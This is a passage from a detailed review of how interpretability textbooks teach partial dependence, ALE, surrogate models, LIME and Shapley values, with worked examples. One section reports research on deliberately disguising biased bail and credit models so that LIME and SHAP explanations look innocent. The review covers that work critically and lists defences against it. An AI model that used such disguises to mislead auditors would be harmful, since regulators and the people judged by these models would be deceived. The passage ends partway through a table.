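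ALE avoids this by averaging differences. For homes of about 30 square metres, the analyst asks the model for each home's price as if it had 31 square metres, subtracts the price as if it had 29, and averages the results. Each home keeps its own number of rooms, so the rooms can't cause the difference, and no home moves far from its real size. Doing this across the whole range and adding up the steps gives the curve:

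$$\text{ALE}(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in N_k} \left[ f\left(z_k, x_C^{(i)}\right) - f\left(z_{k-1}, x_C^{(i)}\right) \right] - c$$

The edges $z_0, z_1, z_2$ and so on divide the range into intervals. $N_k$ is the set of $n_k$ cases whose actual value lies in interval $k$, and $k(v)$ is the interval that contains $v$. Subtracting the constant $c$ makes the average effect zero.

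ALE doesn't help with the original toy example, where the local differences also cancel and the curve is flat. But suppose that $x_2$ is +1 whenever $x_1$ is positive and −1 whenever it is negative. The partial dependence curve is still flat, but half of the combinations it averages over never occur. The ALE curve is a V, because all the real cases on the left have a slope of −1 and all those on the right have a slope of +1. This correctly describes the model's behaviour on real cases. But each ICE curve is still a straight line, so it would be wrong to read the V as a forecast of what would happen to one case as $x_1$ moved from −1 to +1.

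Molnar gives the same warning in general terms. When features are strongly correlated, he says, an ALE curve can only be interpreted locally, because each part of it comes from different cases. He also notes that ALE has no equivalent of ICE curves to show differences between cases. The analyst has to choose the number of intervals, and too many make the curve shaky while too few hide detail. The analyst also has to put categories such as months or colours in some order before the method can work. As a rule of thumb, Molnar still advises using ALE instead of partial dependence, but he slightly prefers partial dependence when the features are uncorrelated.

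Masís teaches partial dependence in one chapter of his first edition and its main weakness in a later one. In that later chapter, Packt's *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) plots* calls ALE "unbiased and much faster" and says that the assumption of uncorrelated features seldom holds. The advice is sound, but "unbiased" could mislead readers. Dandl and colleagues mention that shuffling breaks a feature's links with all the other features, but their sections on importance and feature effects don't warn that this can create impossible cases. Of these texts, Molnar's gives by far the fullest account of the problem.

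He also notes that an analyst may sometimes want predictions for unusual combinations of feature values, for instance if the model will later be used on data unlike its training data. He asks only that the analyst choose this deliberately, rather than get it as a side effect of the plotting method.

### From the model to the world

Molnar explains that a partial dependence curve is causal for the model, because the analyst changes an input and observes what happens to the output. It may not show cause and effect in the real world. For the pneumonia model from the start of his book, a partial dependence plot would show the predicted risk of death falling when asthma changes from "no" to "yes". The plot would describe the model correctly, but the patients with asthma survived because of better treatment, not because of their asthma.

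The curve may also reflect chance in the training. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome that didn't depend on a feature $X_1$ and trained a random forest on only 100 cases. A single curve for $X_1$ didn't show how uncertain it was. They then drew ten new datasets, trained a forest on each, and plotted all the curves together to show the variation. For someone using the model to learn about the world, that variation matters more than the shape of any one curve.

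The curve does estimate a real effect under certain conditions, because the average in the partial dependence formula has the same form as a standard statistical adjustment for *confounders*, which are factors that influence both the feature and the outcome. The model must be accurate, its other features must include every confounder, and none of those other features can be a consequence of the feature under study. A good score on test data is evidence only that the model is accurate.

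## How do the books teach surrogate models and LIME?

Partial dependence and permutation importance describe one feature at a time. A *surrogate model* is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one, in an attempt to show the complex model's whole rule at once. *Global surrogates*, a section of the first edition of Masís's Packt book, describes the global version as a readable model that learns from the black box's predictions. For the apartment model, an analyst would replace the actual prices in the data with the model's predictions, fit a short decision tree or a linear regression to them, and read the result. The surrogate is not fitted to the actual prices, so it is evidence about the model and not about the housing market.

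The analyst then has to check how good the imitation is. The usual measure is R squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(g(x_i) - f(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\right)^2}$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the black box's prediction for case $i$, $g(x_i)$ is the surrogate's, and $\bar{f}$ is the black box's average prediction. A value of 1 means the surrogate reproduces every prediction, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average. Dandl and colleagues' check on their credit tree lacked this comparison with a constant prediction. There is no agreed value above which a surrogate is good enough to interpret.

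### A good fit on average

Even a very high R squared can hide a bad fit on the cases that matter. Suppose the predictions for 1,000 apartments have a standard deviation of €100,000, and the model takes €50,000 off the price of each of the 50 apartments with a cat ban. A surrogate matches the model exactly on the other 950 apartments but has no term for cats, so it is €50,000 too high on each of the 50:

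$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{50 \cdot 50{,}000^2}{1{,}000 \cdot 100{,}000^2} = 0.9875$$

A reader of this surrogate would conclude that cat bans don't affect the predicted price. Rare cases contribute little to the average error, but people often want an explanation because a case is rare. The remedy is to compute the error separately for the group in question, which takes one extra line of code.

A close fit doesn't show that the surrogate uses the same features as the model, because the surrogate can use a correlated feature instead.

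One alternative to imitating the whole model is to explain individual predictions. In *Employing LIME*, Masís (2023) motivates these local methods by pointing out that global measurements may not apply to a single case.

### LIME step by step

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a surrogate around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with this procedure:

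1. Make many altered versions of the input.
2. Get the black box's prediction for each version.
3. Give each version a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted predictions. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Formally, the explanation of an input $x$ is the simple model that minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

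$G$ is the set of simple models to choose from, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The first term is the weighted error of the imitation:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\left(f(z) - g(z')\right)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each $z$ is an altered version of the input, $z'$ is the same version in a form that people can read, and $D$ is a distance. The weighting function $\pi_x$ is called the kernel, and $\sigma$ is the *kernel width*. With a small $\sigma$, only versions very close to the input get much weight.

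Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to infinity for any linear model with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients. Solving the resulting problem exactly is intractable, so they first select $K$ features with the lasso, a regression method that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit their coefficients by ordinary least squares. In the chapter *LIME*, Molnar writes that in practice the software minimises only the first term and the user chooses $K$.

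LIME can reveal that a model relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the words behind the prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same headers, so the problem did not show up in the accuracy score.

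### Altering text, images and tables

For text, LIME's alterations are deletions. Molnar takes a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a deep decision tree rates as spam with a probability of 0.99. He lists five shortened versions. The probability stays at 0.99 in the two that keep "channel!" and is 0.17 in the three that don't. A version's weight is the share of words that remain, so deleting one word of seven gives 0.86. LIME assigns "channel!" a coefficient of 6.18. (This can't be a change in probability, which could be at most 1.)

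The same tree classifies "PSY is a good guy" as legitimate. LIME gives every word in that comment a coefficient of zero, because deleting any single word doesn't change the prediction. The comment presumably passes because it *lacks* words like "channel!", but LIME can't show that because it only deletes words.

Changing one pixel of a photograph would barely affect the prediction, so for images LIME works with *superpixels*, connected patches of similar colour, and paints some of them grey. Verena Haunschmid, who wrote this part of Molnar's chapter, used a photograph of bread in a bowl that a network labelled "bagel" with a probability of 0.77. She found the explanation very reasonable, even though the label is wrong because the bread has no holes. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain why, because the tone covers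 the whole image.

These readable versions let the surrogate use features other than the model's own. A text classifier may work on long lists of numbers that stand for words, while the explanation uses the words.

LIME's sampling causes the most trouble with tabular data. It draws new values for each feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, so the samples centre on the middle of the data and not on the case being explained. Molnar calls this problematic, but adds that it makes some samples more likely to get a different prediction from that case, and LIME can't learn an explanation unless some do. The draws also ignore correlations between features, so they can again produce an apartment with ten rooms in 30 square metres.

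*LIME Pitfalls*, a set of slides from the LMU Munich course, lists two remedies. One is to sample near the case, which is hard when there are many features or a mix of numerical and categorical ones. The other is to fit the surrogate to real training data, which works only if enough of it lies near the case. The R package iml uses the second remedy, according to its documentation on the R Project site, and also measures distance differently by default. Two analysts who each report "the LIME explanation" of the same prediction can therefore disagree because they used different software.

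### The kernel width decides the answer

For example, say a model with one feature computes $f(x) = |x|$, and we want to explain its prediction at $x = 1$, where the slope is 1. We sample the model at −3, −1, 1 and 3, where it outputs 3, 1, 1 and 3, and fit a straight line to these points.

| Weights of the four samples | Slope of the line |
|---|---|
| All equal | 0 |
| Kernel with σ = 5 | 0.07 |
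| Kernel with σ = 2 | 0.42 |
| Kernel with σ = 1 | 0.50 |
| Zero for −3 and −1, equal for 1 and 3 | 1 |

The model is the same in every row. With equal weights, the feature seems to have no effect, but with weights that ignore the negative points, raising $x$ by one raises the prediction by one.

LIME's kernel can't produce the slope in the last row with these samples, because −1 and 3 are equally far from 1 and always get the same weight. Narrowing the kernel brings the slope no further than 0.5. By then almost all the weight lies on the single point $x = 1$, and a line of any slope can pass through one point. Penalising large coefficients makes this worse. Silva tells his students that the official implementation uses ridge regression, which applies such a penalty. The slope here then falls back to zero as the weights of the other points vanish. *s-LIME* (2022) reports the general problem.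 LIME assumes that a model looks simpler closer to a case, but with the current design the surrogate can degenerate as the kernel width approaches zero.

Molnar gives a similar example in which three widths produce three different lines for a curved function, and he asks whether the "true" local effect is negative, positive or absent. The default width in the Python software is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. The square root makes sense because typical distances between standardised data points grow at that rate as features are added, but Molnar asks where the 0.75 comes from and has no answer.

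The right width depends on what the user wants to know, so more computing power wouldn't settle it. Many tabular models, including random forests, predict in steps, so at a small enough width every feature of almost every case has a slope of zero, which is correct but useless. An owner considering a 20-square-metre extension needs a neighbourhood about that wide, while someone worried about rounding errors in the measurements needs a much narrower one.

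Porcari, Breschi and Formentin's *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME* proposes an automatic procedure for choosing the kernel width, although the LMU slides say none exists. An outer optimisation tunes the width while an inner one fits the surrogate. The paper also proposes a surrogate made of several linear pieces, two of which would fit $|x|$ perfectly. Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo's *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME* examines how to choose widths so that explanations using different distance measures can be compared fairly, since a width that is narrow for one measure may be wide for another. A tuned width is at least reproducible, but whether it suits the owner's question depends on the objective being optimised.

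Silva's slides misplace the kernel width, printing it outside the exponential, where it divides every weight by the same number. A student who coded the formula as printed could not use the width to control which samples count as near.

### Different runs, different explanations

LIME's samples are random, so a second run on the same prediction can give a different explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights the samples. The argument is weak, since uneven weights leave fewer samples with much influence on the result. A standard formula for the effective number of samples divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For the four samples above with σ = 1, it gives about 1.07.

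The books give this warning often, but the evidence from practice is limited. Molnar reports from his own experience that repeated sampling can change the explanation, but he gives no figures. He also cites a 2018 paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who found in a simulation that two very close points could have very different explanations. That is a separate problem, because explanations of neighbouring inputs may differ when the model really does behave differently at each, whereas repeated runs on one input differ only by chance.

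Silva lists unstable results as a drawback too, but his sample code fixes the random seed, so a student who reruns the script sees the same chart every time. Students would learn more by changing the seed ten times and plotting the spread, as Biecek and Burzykowski do for their random orderings. Drawing more samples reduces the noise and takes little extra time for small models. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples in under three seconds on a laptop. More samples don't remove the effect of the kernel width, however, because even with a million samples each width would give its own very stable answer.

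### Models built to look innocent

The errors described so far were accidental, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can deliberately build a biased model whose explanations look innocuous. This is possible because, as the previous section explained, both methods explain a model using its behaviour on artificial inputs, which may differ from its behaviour on real people.

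"Fooling LIME and SHAP" uses data on 6,172 criminal defendants scored by COMPAS, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. For each dataset, it starts with a model that decides by race alone or, for the loans, by gender alone. It then disguises the model and measures how often the explanation ranks an innocuous feature, instead of race or gender, as the most important.

| Dataset | LIME misled | Same decisions as the openly biased model | SHAP misled | Same decisions as the openly biased model |
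|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

For one defendant, the LIME coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and an irrelevant feature got a coefficient of magnitude 0.42 instead. The result for LIME is close to the worst possible. The result for SHAP is weaker, because the disguise changed up to a quarter of the decisions. In a variant with two innocuous features, the success rate also fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on the communities data.

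The disguise worked equally well on COMPAS at kernel widths from 0.15 to 0.95 times the square root of the number of features, so an auditor who tried several widths would not have detected it. Running both LIME and SHAP would have helped more, because models designed to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, though those designed to mislead SHAP sometimes misled LIME too.

A misleading explanation harms the person who receives it. In the setting that Slack and colleagues describe, a company wants to use a biased model for decisions about bail, parole or credit, and customers and regulators examine the model before they approve it. The company knows what its model does but deceives the regulator, and the defendant or applicant suffers the consequences. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) likewise defines the attacker's aim as deceiving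 the explanation's recipient.

Molnar reports the finding by Slack and colleagues in one sentence, as manipulation by the data scientist. Silva's shorter version, "many parameters for data scientists to hide biases", describes a different threat. A data scientist can pick a kernel width that gives a flattering explanation, but a regulator can undo that by running LIME again with other settings. Slack and colleagues kept the software's default settings and manipulated the model itself, so running LIME again doesn't help.

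Baniecki and Biecek survey several defences, including sampling that focuses on suitable data, changes to how developers train the model, and averaging the explanations from several methods. In their example of averaging, an attacker altered an image to change one method's explanation, but the average of three other methods was less affected. Because the attack changed the input, not the model, the example is only indirect evidence about disguised models. They say it is still debated whether to repair the explanation methods or the models. *SHLIME* (2025) specifically addresses the attacks by Slack and colleagues and reprints their COMPAS results for reference.

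A regulator could catch models as crude as these without any explanation method. The openly biased COMPAS model gave every African-American defendant one label and everyone else the other, so a table of its decisions on real cases, broken down by race, would have exposed it and most of its disguised versions. Subtler bias, through features that stand in for race, would be harder to catch this way.

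### What the books tell readers to do

Molnar's warnings are the strictest. He calls the choice of neighbourhood for tabular data LIME's biggest problem and says it is unsolved. He recommends the method "only with great care" and concludes that researchers must still solve many problems before anyone can apply it safely. *LIME and Neighborhood*, a student chapter by Kopper that Molnar supervised, examines the neighbourhood problem only for tabular data, where it is most critical.

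However, Molnar's only advice on choosing a kernel width is to try different settings and see whether the explanations make sense, and he admits he has nothing better to offer. This is risky, because an analyst who adjusted the width until the wolf classifier's explanation looked sensible might stop at the false one that highlighted the wolf. Reporting the explanation at several widths, with the weighted R squared for each, would avoid this. In the $|x|$ example, the weighted R squared is 0 with equal weights, approaches 0.5 as the kernel narrows, and reaches 1 only for the line with the correct slope.

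The handbooks criticise LIME more mildly. Masís (2023), in *Comparing SHAP with LIME*, praises LIME as fast and adaptable to all kinds of data, then says that it lacks strict principles and rests on the intuition that neighbours are alike, so it can require "tricky parameter tuning". In his first edition, he writes of defining the neighbourhood size "optimally", which implies that an optimum exists and a skilled analyst can find it. Another Packt handbook introduces the LIME library as "a robust framework" that provides human-friendly explanations. "Robust" may be a fair description of the software, but a beginner could easily think it describes the explanations.

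Masís also considers it an advantage of SHAP that it needs no such tuning. KernelSHAP, one way to compute SHAP values, is essentially LIME with weights taken from game theory, so the user does not have to choose a kernel width. The user still has to choose the data that supply the replacement values.

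## How do the books teach Shapley values and SHAP?

Shapley values come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn a sum together should divide it when some contribute more than others. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later applied his answer to model predictions, and in 2017 Lundberg and Lee popularized the idea with SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations".

In *Shapley Values*, Molnar treats the four facts about his apartment as the players and divides the gap of −€10,000 among them: +€30,000 for the park, +€10,000 for the area, nothing for the floor and −€50,000 for the cat ban.

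### How the formula divides a prediction

To work out the cat ban's share, Molnar adds the ban to different groups of the other facts, which game theorists call *coalitions*. For the coalition of the park and the area, he draws another apartment at random and copies its floor, because the floor isn't in the coalition. With the cat ban in place, the model predicts €310,000. He then also copies the other apartment's rule on cats, which allows them, and the prediction rises to €320,000. The ban therefore contributes −€10,000 to this coalition.

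Another coalition, or another random apartment, would give a different figure. The Shapley value is a weighted average of them all:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the number of features, $S$ is a coalition without feature $j$, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the rest take values from other cases. The fraction is the coalition's weight, which is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$ when all the features are put in random order. Eight coalitions exclude the cat ban. The empty one and the one with all three other features have a weight of 1/4 each, and the remaining six have 1/12 each.

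Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.
- **Symmetry:** two features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two. For a random forest, this means that an analyst can compute the shares for each tree and average them.

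Efficiency also makes some mistakes easy to catch. Molnar describes a prediction of 4,945 bicycle rentals as 422 below the average prediction of 4,524. The prediction is above the average, so the shares must add up to a positive number.

### How software estimates the values

Computing Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. *Shapley Values for Local Explanations*, a set of slides from the LMU Munich course, gives the example of ten features, which can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. Grouping the orders by coalition leaves only 1,024 cases, but that number doubles with every new feature, and each coalition requires a separate average over the data.

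The usual solution is to sample random orders, as Biecek and Burzykowski do for Johnny D. For each order, the analyst also draws a random apartment from the data. Features that come before the cat ban in the order keep the values of the apartment being explained, and those after it take the values of the random apartment. Molnar calls these mixtures "Frankenstein's Monsters". The analyst runs the model on the mixture twice, once with the cat ban and once with the random apartment's rule on cats, and records the difference between the two predictions. The average of many differences estimates the cat ban's Shapley value.

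In his chapter *SHAP*, Molnar describes a better version that goes through each order forwards and then backwards, adding one feature at a time. Each prediction serves as the "after" for one feature and the "before" for the next. For the apartment and one random case, eight predictions give two contributions for each of the four features, instead of the sixteen predictions that separate calculations would need. The Python package shap uses ten orders by default. The estimated shares always add up to the correct total, however few orders the analyst samples, so the individual bars in a chart can be inaccurate even when their total is right.

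*KernelSHAP* gets the values from a regression instead. Each row of its data is a coalition, with a one for every feature that is present and a zero for every feature that is absent, and the target is the model's prediction for that coalition. If the rows have the right weights, the coefficients of a linear model are the Shapley values:

$$\pi(S)=\frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{|S|}\,|S|\,(p-|S|)}$$

With ten features, SHAP gives a coalition of one feature 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. Molnar's intuition is that we learn a feature's separate effect when it is alone and its effect with all the interactions when it joins last, but we learn little about any one feature from a half-full coalition. LIME instead gives a coalition less weight the more features it is missing.

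KernelSHAP's weight formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) explain that one can give these two coalitions a huge weight or force the regression to fit them exactly. KernelSHAP is slow, and Molnar reports that it is no longer the default in the shap package.

*TreeSHAP* is much faster, but it works only for models made of decision trees. A tree of depth five, with at most five splits on any path, has at most 32 different predictions, so adding a feature to a coalition often can't change anything. TreeSHAP follows the branches and skips those coalitions. According to Molnar, this replaces a factor of $2^p$ in the computing time with the square of the tree's depth. With 30 features and a depth of five, the factor is 25 instead of about a billion. Molnar says he hasn't fully understood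 the algorithm, and he gives readers only the rough idea.

### What replaces an absent feature

A model can't make a prediction with a feature missing, so every method has to substitute values for that feature, and the explanation depends on which values it uses. In one of Molnar's examples, a model correctly gives a male Adelie penguin a low probability of being female. When he compares the bird with all the penguins in the data, which include three species, its bill length pushes the prediction most strongly towards female, presumably because Adelie penguins have short bills. When he compares it only with other Adelie penguins, its body weight is the main reason for the low probability. Neither explanation is wrong, because each is relative to a different comparison group.

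Once the reference data is chosen, there are still two ways to draw the replacements. *Marginal* replacement draws them from any case in the data, while *conditional* replacement draws them only from cases that match the input on the features already in the coalition. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a small example. The model is $f = x_1$, where $x_1$ is a fair coin flip recorded as 0 or 1. A second feature, $x_2$, is an exact copy of $x_1$ that the model ignores. The input is (1, 1).

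| Features in the coalition | $v$, marginal | $v$, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. Under marginal replacement, knowing $x_2$ says nothing about the $x_1$ that goes into the model. Under conditional replacement, $x_2 = 1$ means that $x_1$ must also be 1. Each feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

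$$\text{Marginal: }\; \phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 + 0) = 0$$

$$\text{Conditional: }\; \phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.5 + 0) = 0.25, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5 + 0) = 0.25$$

Conditional replacement gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal replacement is right. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world, so we can find out what an input does by setting it and leaving the other inputs alone. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional average and used the marginal average only as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with the marginal average, and they warn other researchers against "improving" it by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

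Aas and colleagues argue that ignoring correlations can make explanations very wrong. They estimate the conditional average in several ways, for instance by giving more weight to training cases that resemble the one being explained. In a simulation with a linear model and three normally distributed features, all their estimates were more accurate than KernelSHAP's once the correlation between the features passed 0.05.

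This result doesn't settle the dispute, because Aas and colleagues define the "true" values as the conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues could accept every number and still object to that definition. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that, for a linear model, marginal replacement gives each feature its coefficient times its distance from the average. Most people would work out the same figure by hand, but it counts as an error in the simulation whenever the features are correlated.

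Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, tested conditional replacement on data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven got non-zero values too. They also found that the method breaks down when data is sparse. If nobody else in the data shares any of a patient's exact measurements, fixing a single measurement leaves only that patient. Whichever feature comes first in the order then gets all the credit, and the average over orders is the same for every feature, whatever the model does. Counting similar patients as matches helps, but nobody knows how similar they should be. (LIME's kernel width raises the same problem.)

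Sundararajan and Najmi themselves propose filling every gap from a single chosen input, the *baseline*. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could have her age but a better education, so the explanation would attribute the rejection only to things she can change. They concede that choosing a baseline is extra work for the user and that sometimes no choice is compelling.

Marginal replacement also has a drawback. According to the LMU slides, $v(S)$ is partial dependence for a set of features, so it relies on the same impossible cases. Slack and colleagues exploited these cases to disguise biased models. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice of replacement method a catch-22.

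Defenders of Shapley values reply that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions should depend on the application. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither is right in general. Someone who wants to know whether a lending model uses an applicant's age should use the marginal version, because the conditional version can misleadingly give age a nonzero score even when the model ignores it. Someone who worries that the model relies on a stand-in for age may learn more from the conditional version. This advice is sensible, but readers can't tell which of these questions a chart addresses if it is labelled only "SHAP values".

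### Which axiom fails?

Molnar's two chapters give different accounts of what is wrong with conditional replacement. *Shapley Values* says it violates the symmetry axiom, and *SHAP* says it violates the dummy axiom. Both cite papers by Sundararajan and Najmi and by Janzing and colleagues, which support the *SHAP* chapter's account. The coin example violates the dummy axiom because a feature the model ignores gets credit.

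Sundararajan and Najmi give an example of a symmetry failure in an appendix. The model adds two features, each either 1 or 2. One is 2 with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$. For the input (2, 2), their Shapley values are $1-p$ and $1-q$, although the model treats them alike. But the features are independent, so marginal and conditional replacement give the same result, and the objection applies equally to the version Molnar prefers. Janzing and colleagues don't consider it an objection, because if a feature is almost always 2, its being 2 does little to explain why this prediction is above average.

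Conditional replacement violates none of the axioms, because they concern the coalition values $v$, and in the conditional column of the table, $x_2$ adds to $v$ when it comes first. The axiom fails only when read as a statement about the model, which is how nearly everyone reads it.

In the first and second editions of his book, Masís writes that SHAP values "violate the dummy property". This is wrong as a general statement, because marginal SHAP always gives zero to a feature the model ignores, though conditional versions can violate the property. In the same passage of the second edition, he criticises KernelSHAP for filling gaps with random values, which can put too much weight on unlikely cases. That is a weakness of marginal replacement, so he attributes the weaknesses of two different versions to one method. The confusion may come from the software, because TreeSHAP originally used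 a version close to conditional replacement. Janzing and colleagues noted in November 2019 that its developers had already changed this.

Molnar's warning that that older, "path-dependent" TreeSHAP can give credit to features with no influence on the prediction also needs a qualification. The method fills gaps using the share of training cases that went down each branch. Kumar and colleagues reply that trees contain no information about features they don't use. They are right about a tree that splits only on $x_1$, where the copy $x_2$ gets zero credit. Molnar's claim holds in a rarer case, where a tree splits on $x_2$ first, then splits on $x_1$ in both branches and ends with the same predictions in each. The split on $x_2$ doesn't affect the output. But if the two features are correlated, the splits on $x_1$ divide the training cases in different proportions in the two branches, and $x_2$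 gets some credit.

### "The only explanation method with a solid theory"

Molnar describes the Shapley value this way in *Shapley Values*, and the LMU slides also list its "solid theoretical foundation" as an advantage. The theorem behind the claim is sound. Once the value of every coalition is fixed, only one division satisfies the four axioms. However, the theorem doesn't cover how to set those values. Sundararajan and Najmi even say that the variety of methods for setting them makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

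The word "only" is also too strong. Sundararajan and Najmi give a uniqueness theorem, based on a slightly different list of axioms, for *integrated gradients*, a method for neural networks that adds up slopes between a baseline and the input. For the model $(x_1+x_2)^3$, with the input (5, 1) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives shares of 180 and 36, while Shapley values with the same baseline give 170 and 46. Both pairs add up to 216, and each comes from a method proved to be the only one that satisfies its list of axioms.

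*SHAP* contains a smaller mistake. Lundberg and Lee replaced the usual axioms with three of their own. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's share not fall if its contributions rise or stay the same. Molnar repeats their claim that symmetry follows from consistency. Sundararajan and Najmi had already refuted this claim with a method that puts the features in one fixed order and credits each with whatever it adds when its turn comes. This method satisfies all three of the new axioms. But for the model $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with every feature equal to 1 in the input and almost always 0 in the data, it gives nearly all the credit to whichever feature comes last, whereas the Shapley values are equal.

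The axioms may not all suit explanation. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) calls the control they provide "coveted". Efficiency and dummy are easy to defend, but additivity is harder. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that describes it as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Additivity is natural for an average of trees, but many models multiply features or combine them in other ways.

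Kumar and colleagues show that when a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets the same share of the prediction, whatever its size. The average prediction stays at zero until the last feature joins the coalition, so all the value appears at that point. For $f = x_1 \cdot x_2$ and the input (10, 0.1), the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. This split is fair in Shapley's sense, since neither feature changes the average prediction alone, but it doesn't show how the two features differ.

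In another of their examples, the model is $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$ and $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, so the average prediction is 0. A person with $x = 1$ gets a prediction of 2, so her only feature has a Shapley value of +2. Any change in $x$ would lower her prediction, because 2 is the maximum, but the positive Shapley value might lead her to conclude that a higher $x$ would raise it. Molnar recommends showing Shapley values alongside ceteris paribus or ICE plots, which would reveal the peak. Bilodeau and colleagues later proved a general impossibility theorem about inferences like hers.

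In *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, Biecek and Burzykowski describe the mismatch between game theory and model explanation better than Molnar does. They write that the aim in a game is to distribute the payoff, but someone studying a model wants to know how the players *affect* the payoff. They warn that Shapley values may mislead whenever a model isn't additive. This is a serious limitation because people mostly use these methods on models that aren't additive. They don't warn about correlated features in the chapter.

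### Who counts as a player?

The formula also takes the list of players for granted. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant copy of a feature changes the conditional values, even if the predictions stay the same. In the coin example, $x_1$ gets 0.5 if it is the only feature on the list, 0.25 if its copy is there too, and about 0.17 if there are two copies. An auditor who wanted a sensitive feature to look unimportant could simply include a few of its close relatives. (One of Sundararajan and Najmi's objections relies on the same effect. Their example of a failure of additivity works only because they leave a feature off the list for each simple model and put it back for the sum.)

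*Asymmetric Shapley values* offers a partial remedy that gives up symmetry and averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If $x_1$ causes its copy $x_2$, $x_1$ always comes first and gets the full 0.5. But if $x_2$ is the cause, $x_2$ gets the full 0.5 and $x_1$ gets nothing, even though $x_1$ is the only feature the model uses. This might be a good account of where the prediction comes from in the world, but it is a bad account of how the model computes it. Kumar and colleagues object that the answer depends heavily on what the analyst already believes about the causes.

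They also doubt that the values serve the people who ask for explanations. A Shapley explanation explains why a prediction differs from the average prediction, but there may be no actual case with the average prediction, and it may not be what anyone expected. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Another study found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. Aas and colleagues, on the other side, cite Lundberg and Lee's finding that Shapley values agree with human explanations more closely than LIME does, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful to the model.

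### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva make the broadest criticism, starting from logic instead of averages. They look for sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take, and which lose that guarantee if any feature is removed. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set and *irrelevant* if it belongs to none. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they show that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value, that a relevant one can have a value of zero, and that both can happen in the same explanation. These are exact values, so better sampling wouldn't help.

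A small loan model illustrates the conflict. It approves anyone who has a guarantor or has no debts. Half of all applicants have a guarantor, half have debts, and the two are independent, so marginal and conditional replacement give the same result. One applicant has both a guarantor and debts, and the model approves her.

| Known facts | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| She has a guarantor | 1 |
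| She has debts | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

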